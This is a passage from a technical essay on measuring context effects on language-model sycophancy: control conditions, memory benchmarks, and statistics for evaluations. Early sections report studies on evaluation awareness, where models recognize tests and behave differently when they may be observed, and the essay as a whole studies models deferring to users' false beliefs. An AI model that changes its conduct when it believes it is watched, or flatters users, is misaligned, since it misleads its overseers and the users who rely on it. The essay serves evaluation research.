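| Ordinary requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard classifier relied almost entirely on layout. When a model rewrote ordinary requests in academic language without changing their layout, the classifier still labeled almost none of them as tests.

Still, the 94.5% counts as an error only because the requests originally came from users. Anyone who saw one with four lettered options would probably take it for a test question, and the model might too. The 0% is also unsurprising, because a single line of dialogue contains little to suggest a test. The second classifier's success is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it had seen examples from all four groups and may have learned to recognize the style of MuTual or of the rewriting model rather than a prompt's purpose.

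When models explain how they recognize a test, small ones mostly mention surface features. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that layout and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters. The share was about 60% in models with around 12 billion, which more often mentioned known benchmarks or the apparent intention behind the prompt. These stated reasons may not be what determined the models' answers.

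A model's statements are also a poor guide to its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. In the paper's experiments, a linear probe could partly separate benchmark prompts from users' messages in all six models. But the probe's score hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19, and in most models a random direction did about as well. Fewer than 7% of any model's answers showed even weak signs of awareness, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

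### Several kinds of awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. For example, a model that is good at labeling transcripts as tests doesn't necessarily have a clear signal of evaluation awareness in its activations.

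They also checked how much of the apparent awareness came from layout. The models rated how likely each prompt was to be a test. Their score was the chance that they rated a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. On ordinary transcripts, the best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.622, and the chat version of Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. In a separate task about whether developers were overseeing the model, paraphrasing the prompts significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 36 models.

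Nayan and colleagues then tested whether telling models about a test changes what they do. They added different sentences to 200 harmful requests and gave the requests to 35 models. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the drop in the grader condition doesn't by itself show that models behave better under observation. Perhaps any remark about the status of a request makes models more careful. Random variation in the procedure is an unlikely explanation for the drops, because the average difference was 0.14 points in a control with harmless prompts that were identical in every condition.

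Models that were better at recognizing tests tended to change their behavior less in response to such sentences (ρ = −0.79). This was the only significant correlation, and it held after correcting for model size. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving the activations toward the "test" side made the model comply with harmful requests more often, whereas a model that behaves well when watched would be expected to comply less often.

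Other studies summarized by Heidari and colleagues also had conflicting results. One found that open reasoning models' behavior on benchmarks changed little when they said they were being tested. Another found that saying so made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and a third found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the test seems to measure.

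### Inference or reaction to layout

An experimenter can check whether a model infers that it is being tested by changing what the prompt says about its purpose while keeping the layout the same. Suppose a model agrees with 10% of false claims in a test layout and 18% in ordinary messages. If telling the model that an ordinary message is part of a test lowers the rate to 10%, this inference is a plausible explanation for the difference. If the rate stays at 18%, the layout probably matters in some other way. The experimenter should compare the added sentence with one of similar length saying that the request is real, because Nayan and colleagues found that either kind of statement can change behavior.

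The effect of telling GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey fits the inference account. So does an experiment in which Song and colleagues kept the rating scale but made it less obvious what each item measured, for instance by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation in the answers that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24%, with a decline in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, with a decline in only five models. The layout was the same throughout, so it can't be the only reason the original answers were so consistent. But a model can recognize that an item is about talkativeness without inferring that it is being tested.

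The layout better explains why reversing the depression scale and planting answers changed the models' responses, since neither change gave the models a new reason to think someone was testing them. I suspect that both mechanisms are common and that their relative importance varies between models, since the same planted answers fully determined Llama 3.1 8B's responses but only partly determined GPT-4 Turbo's.

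An evaluator who only wants to know how a model treats users doesn't need to decide between these explanations, because under either one, a rate measured in a test layout may not hold for ordinary messages. The evaluator can check this by presenting the same item in both layouts. The test version could be "Question: I think antibiotics cure colds. Am I right? (A) Yes (B) No. Answer:" and the ordinary version just "I think antibiotics cure colds. Am I right?" The claim and the user's confidence are the same in both. A third version, the ordinary message followed by "Answer only yes or no", would show how much of any difference comes from restricting the answer.

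The same control is useful when studying context length. A multiple-choice question on its own looks like a test, but it may look less like one after an hour of conversation about cooking. If that conversation makes the model agree more often with false claims presented in the test layout but not in ordinary messages, it may have weakened the effect of the layout without making the model more deferential to users.

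## Control conditions for behavioral evaluations

If a model answers a probe differently after a long personal chat, something in the chat changed the answer. To find out what, evaluators need additional conditions, each differing as little as possible from one of the others.

### Twelve conditions

The last column of the table lists the condition to compare with, and the middle columns show what stays the same and what changes between the two conditions.

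| Condition | Stays the same | Changes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, run twice | Everything | Nothing | First run against second: ordinary inconsistency |
| Neutral conversation, with as many tokens and turns as the user's own | Probe | Unrelated talk comes first | Against probe alone: length and having earlier turns |
| The same text as one document | Every word | No turns or roles | Against neutral conversation: conversational format |
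| Stranger's conversation | Tokens and turns | Personal talk, casual register, clues to a person | Against neutral conversation: social content and having any user to infer |
| User's own conversation | Tokens, turns, register, amount of personal talk | The clues are true | Against stranger's conversation: accurate user information |
| Own conversation with balanced replies | The user's messages | The assistant agrees and corrects equally often | Against own conversation: carry-over from earlier answers |
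| Placebo text | Probe | An irrelevant notice sits where a profile would | Against probe alone: extra text in that place |
| Stranger's profile | Length, layout, position | The text describes a person | Against placebo: any description of a user |
| User's own profile | Length, layout, position | The description is true | Against stranger's profile: accurate user information |
| Personalization instruction with an empty profile | Probe | The prompt asks for personalization but offers nothing to use | Against probe alone: the instruction |
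| Probe in a test layout | The claim and the user's confidence | Lettered options or an answer field | Against ordinary layout: looking like a test |
| Factual question | The whole earlier context | The user makes no claim | Across contexts: loss of ability |

Running the probe twice without context shows how much of a change is noise. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 the same questions twice with no context, and it switched from the correct answer to one particular wrong answer about 1% of the time.

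*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gives simulated financial agents a mandate and, in one condition, repeats it at every step. In the placebo condition, a legal notice of the same length appears in the same place. The estimated probability that an agent's language fit its intended persona was 66.5% with no repetition, 62.7% with the notice and 87.3% with the repeated mandate, so the extra text alone did not strengthen the persona. The mandates changed behavior in opposite directions for different personas, and the overall average showed no significant effect. Effects could cancel out across user profiles in the same way if one user likes blunt criticism and another hates it, so evaluators should look at results for each profile as well as the average.

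The condition with balanced replies is the hardest to build from a real conversation, because the user's next message may respond to something the assistant no longer says. It is easier to keep the real exchanges unchanged and add short new ones in which the assistant corrects a claim. The user should attribute that claim to someone else, so the corrections don't suggest that the user is often wrong.

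### The smallest set for each claim

Few evaluations need all twelve conditions. The table gives the fewest that would support some common claims.

| Claim | Conditions needed |
|---|---|
| Remembering the user raises agreement | Probe alone, stranger's profile, own profile |
| Long chats raise agreement | Probe alone, neutral conversations of at least two lengths |
| Dividing text into turns raises agreement | Neutral conversation, the same text as one document |
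| A casual tone raises agreement | One unrelated conversation in a formal and a casual version, with the same user details stated in both |
| Describing any user raises agreement | Placebo text, several strangers' profiles |
| An agreeable assistant stays agreeable | Own conversation, own conversation with balanced replies |

Each set also needs the factual question if the probes have right answers. If the prompt with the profile contains a personalization instruction, every profile condition should contain it, and the evaluator should add a condition that has the instruction but an empty profile.

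Testing the claim about long chats requires two lengths of earlier text, because the effect may come from having any earlier text at all, as it seemed to for Qwen 7B in Prasad's follow-up experiment.

To test tone, the pair of rewritten conversations is a much better control than a stranger's casual chat. The stranger's chat also introduces a new person and subject, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether those or the casual style raised agreement.

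### Choosing the stranger

A stranger's history usually covers different topics from the user's, so replacing one with the other changes more than whom the history describes. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this matters in a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories. They trained an add-on that supplies the model with six articles from a user's history, then swapped in other histories:

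| History supplied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 |
| A patchwork of other users' articles, matched on category and wording | 78.4 |
| A similar user's | 75.8 |
| None | 74.5 |
| A random user's | 69.2 |

The user's own history appears to add 10.1 points when the only control is a random user's history, but it adds just 0.9 points over the patchwork control. Supplying only the articles' category labels reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random user's, so most of that gap was probably due to topic.

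Performance was also worse with the random history than with no history, so the two aren't interchangeable baselines. Topic should matter more for sorting news than for agreeing with a claim, so the gap may be smaller in a test of sycophancy. But the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who chose strangers as unlike the user as possible, is open to the same objection.

Matching can also be too close. Much of the information about a stranger who shares the user's job, interests and opinions also applies to the user, so the comparison will understate the effect of accurate information. Using several strangers, from very different to very similar, shows how quickly the difference shrinks as similarity increases.

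Evaluators can also scramble the user's own profile. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) keeps the user, the rated items and the distribution of ratings the same, but changes which item received which rating. For a test of sycophancy, a profile that says "trusts her doctor, distrusts financial advisers" could become "trusts financial advisers, distrusts her doctor". Only the user's opinions change, while the topics and nearly all the words stay the same. The evaluator should check that the scrambled profile is still believable, since an odd one might make the model more cautious.

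### Writing and placing the filler

An evaluation needs several fillers on unrelated subjects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked beforehand that their technical filler contained no clues to a persona. Evaluators can check more broadly by showing readers only the filler and asking them to write down who they think the user is, what sort of conversation it is and whether the assistant ever disagrees. If most readers guess the same age, occupation or politics, the evaluators should rewrite the filler.

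Checking the assistant's stance is just as important, because even a chat about recipes can set a pattern of agreement that the model then continues. Evaluators can count the agreements and corrections in each filler and keep the proportions similar across fillers. They should also remove anything relevant to the answer to a probe.

A control conversation made of short exchanges, such as converting ounces to grams or asking for a synonym, is easier to match to a personal chat in number of tokens and turns than one made of long technical answers.

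The probe should always be a separate final message, worded identically each time. Some chat templates may merge two consecutive user messages, which would join the probe to the end of the filler. To prevent this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' software inserts a short assistant message wherever the context would otherwise end with a user message. That inserted message is the text closest to the probe, so it should be bland and the same in every condition that needs it.

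Evaluators should record the position of each part of the context, including whether a profile is in the system prompt or a user message and how many tokens separate it from the probe. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, profiles had less effect when they were farther from the probe. Two teams could therefore test the same profile at different distances, get different results, and not know why if they hadn't recorded its position.

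Position also complicates any test of profile length. Suppose an evaluator doubles a profile by adding one new memory for each old one. Putting the new memories after the old ones moves the old ones further from the probe, while putting them first keeps that distance the same but moves the old ones away from the start of the prompt. The new memories also add information about the user, even if the evaluator rejects any that repeat or contradict an old memory or relate to the probe. A third version of the profile, with placebo text of the same length in place of the new memories, would help separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of more memories.

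### Controls in two memory benchmarks

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with short lists of memories about a user in the system prompt. To measure sycophancy, they paired each list with a question that called for an objective answer, and a judge model scored whether the answer gave in to the user's beliefs. A model failed a question if at least one of its three answers gave in. The median failure rate was 97.8%.

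When five of the models received the same 200 questions without the memories, the average failure rate was about 30%. These failures may reflect the models' ordinary agreeableness. But the judge still received the memories, so it could also have counted an answer as a failure because it matched a belief in the memories, which the model never received.

Showing the judge the same memories in both conditions is still sensible. Hiding them only in the condition without memories would have changed the scoring along with the answers, making the difference between the conditions harder to interpret. For the same reason, the judge should see one fixed version of a doubled profile throughout. But because the judge sees the memories, the 30% isn't a clean measure of sycophancy without memory. A possible improvement is to give the judge the belief as a plain statement, such as "Expensive schools are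 always better", and ask whether the answer endorses it, without mentioning that the user believes it.

Pulipaka and colleagues also replaced the memories with random ones from other questions. On a subset of 50 sycophancy questions, failure rates fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. Most of the failures therefore depend on the content of the memories, not just their presence in the prompt.

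The size of that drop is less informative, because the researchers built the benchmark by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and almost any other memories would cause fewer failures. The search also casts doubt on Pulipaka and colleagues' claim that the sycophancy scenarios approximate the risk in deployment. The benchmark shows that memories can cause these failures, but estimating how often they do would require choosing memories and questions without looking at the models' answers.

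High failure rates leave little room to detect the effect of context. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 98% of the sycophancy questions when they were asked alone and 100% when they followed an unrelated conversation with several user messages. Even a context that strongly encouraged agreement couldn't have added more than two percentage points. Probes that a model fails perhaps 20% to 60% of the time on their own would be better for testing context. In another version of the test, the earlier messages led up to the question, and a model paraphrased the question to fit. This made the conversations more natural, but a difference from the original test could come from the new wording.

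MIST, the benchmark that Bensal and colleagues introduced, compares three ways of handling an earlier conversation: leaving it out, including it in full, and passing it through a commercial memory system that extracts short notes. In each conversation, a simulated user defends a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral dilemma. The model then answers a related multiple-choice question. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that change to the option the user's belief supports. GPT-5.2's rates were:

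| What the model received | Science and medicine (%) | Moral dilemmas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

Length can't explain the increase, since Mem0's notes for the moral dilemmas averaged only 47 tokens. The notes often recorded only what the user believed and left out the assistant's objections. In another experiment on moral dilemmas, Bensal and colleagues made the simulated assistant either supportive or critical. With the full conversation, GPT-5.2's rate was 15.5% after a supportive assistant and 5.3% after a critical one. With Mem0, the rates were 43.7% and 42.1%, so the assistant's objections made almost no difference.

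Bensal and colleagues also varied the text and the prompt separately. These are the sycophancy rates on the moral dilemmas:

| Text supplied | Minimal prompt (%) | Memory system's prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted notes | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Full conversation as plain text | 12.6 | 21.4 |

With the same prompt, the notes produced 10 to 15 points more sycophancy than the full conversation. With the same text, the memory prompt added 4 to 9 points, although it did little more than present the text as a list of "available memories". The 31.2% matches GPT-5.2's average over the three memory systems, so these figures are probably for that model. If so, putting the conversation in one block of text instead of separate turns roughly doubled sycophancy, from 5.7% to 12.6%. Comparing memory with no memory would not have shown how much the prompt and the format contributed.

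MIST has no condition with a stranger's notes or notes on another subject. It can therefore show that extracted notes influence answers more than the conversation they came from, but not how much of this difference depends on the notes being about the user. Some of the changed answers on moral dilemmas may also be reasonable. In one dilemma, a bully demands lunch money. Many parents would advise a child to run, but the benchmark treats standing up to him as correct and running away as sycophantic if the user prefers to avoid confrontation.

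### Redesigning a comparison of memory with no memory

*OP-Bench* compares models without memory to the same models with one of four memory methods. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81.0 out of 100 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. But the prompt for the memory conditions also includes instructions to act as the user's friend and personalize answers, which may account for some of the drop.

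A redesign would cross the instruction with four kinds of text, keeping the probes fixed. Suppose it produced these invented rates of agreement with false claims:

| Text in the profile's place | No instruction (%) | Instruction to personalize (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 28 |
| Placebo text | 20 | 29 |
| Stranger's profile | 22 | 45 |
| User's own profile | 35 | 60 |

The original comparison would include only the 20% and the 60%, a difference of 40 points. In the second column, the instruction alone adds 8 points, extra text adds 1, describing a person adds 16 and describing the right person adds another 15. In the first column, the stranger's profile adds only 2 points to the placebo, while the right profile adds another 13. In this example, the instruction makes the model use whatever profile it receives, even a wrong one.

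The two columns also suggest different remedies. Deleting only the instruction would lower agreement from 60% to 35% and leave the profile available for questions where it helps. Deleting only the profile would lower agreement to 28%, but the model could no longer recommend a restaurant that suits the user's allergies. A more careful instruction is also worth testing. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an instruction to be cautious with memories improved answers when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but made them worse when the model should have used the memory.

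For the empty profile, a prompt with "Use the profile below" and nothing after it may lead the model to request the missing text or invent a user. "No details have been saved yet" is probably a better placeholder. The stranger's profile can come from another user in the benchmark, preferably one with similar interests. This is possible in OP-Bench because it bases its false claims on each user's profile. It would not work with the all-purpose conflicts that Jain and colleagues used, because participants would have had to supply questions from their own lives.

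### Whether the total effect is enough

One objection to isolating length, tone and memory is that users never encounter them separately. If people agree to worse plans after a month with a chatbot, it hardly matters to them which feature of the context was responsible. The objection is right when the goal is to estimate risk. In that case, the evaluator should compare the probe alone with the probe in the full deployed context, including the instructions, and weight the results by how often each kind of context occurs. Subtracting the effect of length would make the product look safer than it is.

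The total change is much less useful for choosing a remedy. Suppose agreement rises by 12 points in ordinary use, and a neutral conversation of the same length raises it by 10. If a company responded by deleting its users' profiles, it might prevent only about 2 points of the increase, and it would lose everything useful the profiles did.

Bensal and colleagues' results show how attribution can help. After tracing much of the extra sycophancy to the extraction of notes, they tried three changes to Mem0. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%. Also extracting notes from the assistant's messages lowered it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation lowered it to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate memory test went from 73.6% to 72.6% with the warning, 75.2% with the assistant's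 messages and 75.7% with summaries. The second change also caused a less visible problem, because Mem0 often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's own opinions, which made the notes unclear about what the user believed.

A test of remedies for sycophancy also needs questions for which the model *should* use what it knows about the user, because a remedy can reduce sycophancy while making the model worse at these questions. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only the memories that were sufficiently similar to the question. With the strictest threshold, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that required a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

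### Whether artificial filler is realistic enough

Real conversations wander, refer back to earlier messages and contain private jokes, and a model may respond to them differently than to a string of unit conversions. Human ratings of MIST conversations suggest the difference is noticeable. Most raters found 90% of the sampled science conversations at least partly realistic, close to the 94% for real chats. But only 38% of the science conversations received a "very realistic" rating from at least one of four raters, compared with 96% of real chats.

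Histories of real conversations are the obvious choice, but long ones are scarce. Jain and colleagues collected their own because conversations in WildChat, a widely used public collection, average only 2.5 turns per user. Participants could delete anything they didn't want to share, and only six did, removing 14 messages in total.

Evaluators can pair each participant's conversation history with neutral filler of the same length, as Jain and colleagues did, and also match the number of turns. Other participants' histories, chosen for similar topics and style, can serve as strangers' conversations. Using the same probes in each condition gives a realistic estimate of the total effect and a controlled estimate of its parts.

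Researchers can publish artificial filler conversations, so other teams can rerun them on later models. Other teams can't do this with the real histories Jain and colleagues collected, because participants were promised that their individual messages would stay confidential. If artificial conversations show about the same difference between a user's own history and a stranger's as real ones do, evaluators can use them to test new models and collect fresh field histories only occasionally. If the results disagree, the field histories are the better guide to risk, and the fillers are probably missing something about how people talk to chatbots.

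## Sample size, statistics and reporting

Many context effects are only a few percentage points. An evaluation with 100 probes will usually miss a 3-point effect, because chance alone can easily produce a larger difference.

### Comparing answers to the same probe

Using the same probes in both conditions removes most of the noise that arises because some probes tempt almost every model to agree and others tempt almost none. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated each of their contrasts in this way:

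1. For each model and probe, they subtracted the score in one condition (1 for inappropriate agreement, 0 otherwise) from the score in the other, which gives −1, 0 or 1.
2. They averaged these differences over the models, so that each probe had a single number.
3. They drew probes at random with replacement, averaged their numbers, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

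The third step draws whole probes because different models' answers to the same probe tend to be similar. Treating 14 models and 3,298 probes as 46,172 independent comparisons would make the interval too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

The personal conversations have a similar problem. The 3,298 probes belong to 953 personas, so three or four probes typically share a history. If the differences within a persona have a correlation of 0.1, the correct interval is about 12% wider than one from resampling probes. Resampling whole personas would account for this correlation.

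### How many probes

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 30% to 33%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. With different probes in each condition, the number needed per condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / d²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two rates and d is their difference. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.33, n is about 3,760 per group, or about 7,520 probes across both groups.

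With the same probes in both conditions, the number is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − d²) / d²

Here c is the share of probes on which the answer changes. If 9% of answers change to agreement and 6% change away from it, c is 0.15 and n is about 1,300. The model answers each probe twice, so the evaluator needs 2,600 answers instead of 7,520.

The saving from pairing depends on c, the share of answers that change between conditions, which evaluators can estimate in a pilot. If 30% of answers change, they need about 2,610 probes. If the answers in the two conditions were unrelated, about 43% would differ and pairing would save nothing.

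Some of the changes are ordinary inconsistency, which evaluators can reduce by averaging several answers to each probe. Suppose 12% of answers change when the model gets the same probes twice in the same condition. Inconsistency then accounts for 0.12 of the 0.149 in the paired formula's middle term. With five answers per probe in each condition, that part falls to 0.024, and about 460 probes are enough. This takes 4,600 answers, so it makes sense mainly when good probes are scarce.

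*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 164 programming problems. To be significant, a difference between two models must reach 11 points if it is unpaired, 8 if it is paired, and only 2 to 4 if it is paired and uses averaged answers. Evaluators have to average the answers to each probe before calculating the confidence interval, because repeated answers are not new probes. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get steadier answers, since this can change the model's behavior.

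Comparing two runs of the same condition also tests the whole procedure, because the true difference is zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for 40 model configurations on questions about self-interest. The 95% interval excluded zero for two configurations, the number expected by chance.

### Why one filler is not enough

Resampling the probes can't show how much the result would change with another filler. Ignoring that uncertainty is an example of what the psycholinguist Herbert Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies it to language models and retells an example that Clark took from Coleman. One experimenter compares a fixed list of nouns with a fixed list of verbs and finds a significant difference. Another draws new lists and finds a significant difference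 in the opposite direction. Both results may be sound for the words tested, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that tests that ignored variation between words or between people could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

A mixed model treats both the probes and the fillers as samples from larger collections:

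log-odds of agreement = b + u_p + x × (e + w_p + v_c)

- x is 1 if a filler comes before the probe and 0 if nothing does.
- b is the log-odds of agreement with a typical probe on its own.
- e is the average effect of filler, which the evaluator wants to know.
- u_p is how much more or less readily the model agrees with probe p than with a typical one.
- w_p is how much more or less filler affects that probe.
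- v_c is how far the effect of filler c differs from that of the average filler.

Standard software estimates e together with the spread of the random terms u, w and v. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes R code for a similar model. The paper recommends adding terms like w_p when each item appears in several conditions, unless the software then fails to find a solution.

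In percentage points, the standard error of the average effect is roughly:

standard error = √(s²/n + t²/F)

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences across n probes, t is the standard deviation of the true effects across fillers, and F is the number of fillers the evaluator used. Adding probes shrinks only the first term.

The technical filler of Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed inappropriate agreement by −1.45 points, with a standard error from the probes of about 0.18. The table shows what the 95% interval would be for different numbers of fillers, if the average effect stayed the same:

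| Fillers | No spread between fillers | Spread of 1 point | Spread of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 to −1.1 | −3.4 to +0.5 | −5.4 to +2.5 |
| 5 | −1.8 to −1.1 | −2.4 to −0.5 | −3.2 to +0.3 |
| 20 | −1.8 to −1.1 | −2.0 to −0.9 | −2.4 to −0.5 |

A single filler gives no information about the spread, so the evaluator cannot tell which column applies. Even if the spread were only 1 point, it would be uncertain with one filler whether such fillers lower agreement on average. The intervals in the table are also calculated as if the spread were known. When it is estimated from five fillers, the interval widens from (−2.4, −0.5) to about (−2.8, −0.1).

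An evaluator can use more fillers without collecting more answers, for example by randomly assigning each of the 3,298 probes to one of 20 fillers, which would give about 165 probes per filler.

The same problem arises with judges and prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. With one judge model, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. More data had narrowed the intervals, but they were centered on a result specific to that judge and prompt.

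A study with one filler can still support a claim about that filler. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions like them. The two need different intervals, so evaluators should state which accuracy they are reporting.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

A non-significant result is weak evidence that context has no effect. Suppose 15% of answers to 100 probes change, half in each direction. The estimated effect is zero, but the 95% interval runs from −7.6 to +7.6 points, so the true effect could be larger than the 7-point increase that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for a matched profile.

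In an equivalence test, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. A company might set the margin at the smallest increase that would lead it to change the product.

In that study, a profile of the wrong person changed inappropriate agreement by +0.35 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to +0.77. The 90% interval is about −0.01 to +0.71, which lies within a margin of 1 point but not 0.5. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval defeats the purpose, since some margin will always be wide enough. Kaplan acknowledges that he did not fix his reference margins in advance, and reports the smallest margin each interval fits within so that readers can apply their own.

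An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. The 90% interval for the technical filler, about −1.7 to −1.2, excludes zero but lies within a margin of 2 points.

Equivalence tests with narrow margins require many probes. If the true effect is zero and 15% of answers change, about 1,430 probes give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 1 point raises the number of probes to about 12,850.

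A claim of no effect also holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it declined extra resources or power 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. An effect of context might likewise depend on the reasoning setting.

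### Rates near zero

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, whose rates of inappropriate agreement without any context ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. In their regression, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.58 for a matched profile. If that ratio applied equally to every model, the lowest rate would rise to 0.28% and the highest to 59.2%. The model with the highest rate would then give about a hundred times as many additional bad answers as the model with the lowest. Evaluators should therefore report both the odds ratio and the absolute change, along with the starting rates.

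A yes-or-no score can also miss changes in a model whose rate is near zero. In the same study, such models often moved from a soft challenge to a neutral answer, which changed their grade on the 0-to-6 scale but not their rate. A graded scale can help in the same way when the rate is near 100%.

### Broken answers and rigid scoring

If evaluators drop contexts that make a model produce nonsense, as Jain and colleagues did for Llama 4 Scout, the remaining contexts may not be typical. Evaluators should set the exclusion rule in advance and apply it to every condition. They can also calculate the result twice, first counting all the missing answers as sycophantic and then counting none of them as sycophantic. If 5% of answers are missing from one condition, the two results will differ by 5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the effects of unrelated filler.

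A model can also give a good answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' reported sensitivity to prompt wording arises this way. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under a conventional scoring method, which compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when a judge model read the answers instead. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

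In an MMLU example from Messing, prompt wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. Another prompt omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many of its answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%.

Some sensitivity remains even when people score the answers. When people scored a sample of answers for Hua and colleagues, only 73% of questions got the same verdict with all 12 templates. Average accuracy can stay stable while many individual answers change, as it did in the medical advice experiments. According to *JudgeSense* (2026), judges are also sensitive to wording, and researchers need to measure this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judging prompts led to the same preferred answer on eight of ten questions with one judge and seven of ten with another, though ten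 questions are too few for a precise estimate.

The scoring method matters in tests of register and length because context can change the style of an answer. If a model says "yep, spot on" after a casual chat and "Yes" without one, a program that searches for "yes" will wrongly record a fall in agreement.

### Blinding and checking the judge

Blind scoring, in which the judge model sees only the probes and answers in random order, works only if the answers don't reveal the condition. To test this, evaluators can have another model guess the condition from the same material. If its guesses are much better than chance, the answers probably contain clues. The sentences with clues may also contain the flattery, so scoring the answers both with and without them is safer than just removing them.

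Blinding doesn't help if the judge reacts to the answer's style. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that judge models can prefer longer answers, particular styles or certain keywords. Suppose 30% of answers are sycophantic in both conditions, and the judge detects 90% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of the other answers when there is no context, but 10% after a personal chat, because those answers are warmer. The measured rates are:

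No context: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 5% = 30.5%

After a chat: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 10% = 34.0%

The 3.5-point increase comes entirely from the judge. To correct for it, evaluators need people to label a sample of answers from each condition without knowing which is which. With h as the share of sycophantic answers that the judge detects and f as the share of other answers that it wrongly flags:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

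For the second condition, the correction gives (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30, but it also adds uncertainty. Even with 300 human labels in that condition, f would be uncertain by about ±4 points, so detecting a small context effect may take thousands of labels. The AI Security Institute proposes a regression that estimates the judge's biases and the models' performance together. A simpler check is to compare the average answer length in each condition and repeat the analysis on pairs of similar length.

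Judge models may also favor their own answers. In the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including its own. They found no significant evidence that it favored itself, but the intervals extend about 10 points either way, so considerable leniency remains possible. If it was equally lenient toward itself in every condition, the differences between conditions should be little affected.

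Using several judges also helps. Messing estimated that, in one safety test, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Bhattacharjee and colleagues planned 26 comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results to at most 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no higher than 0.05 × k/26, where k is its rank, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. After the correction, 24 of the 26 comparisons were significant.

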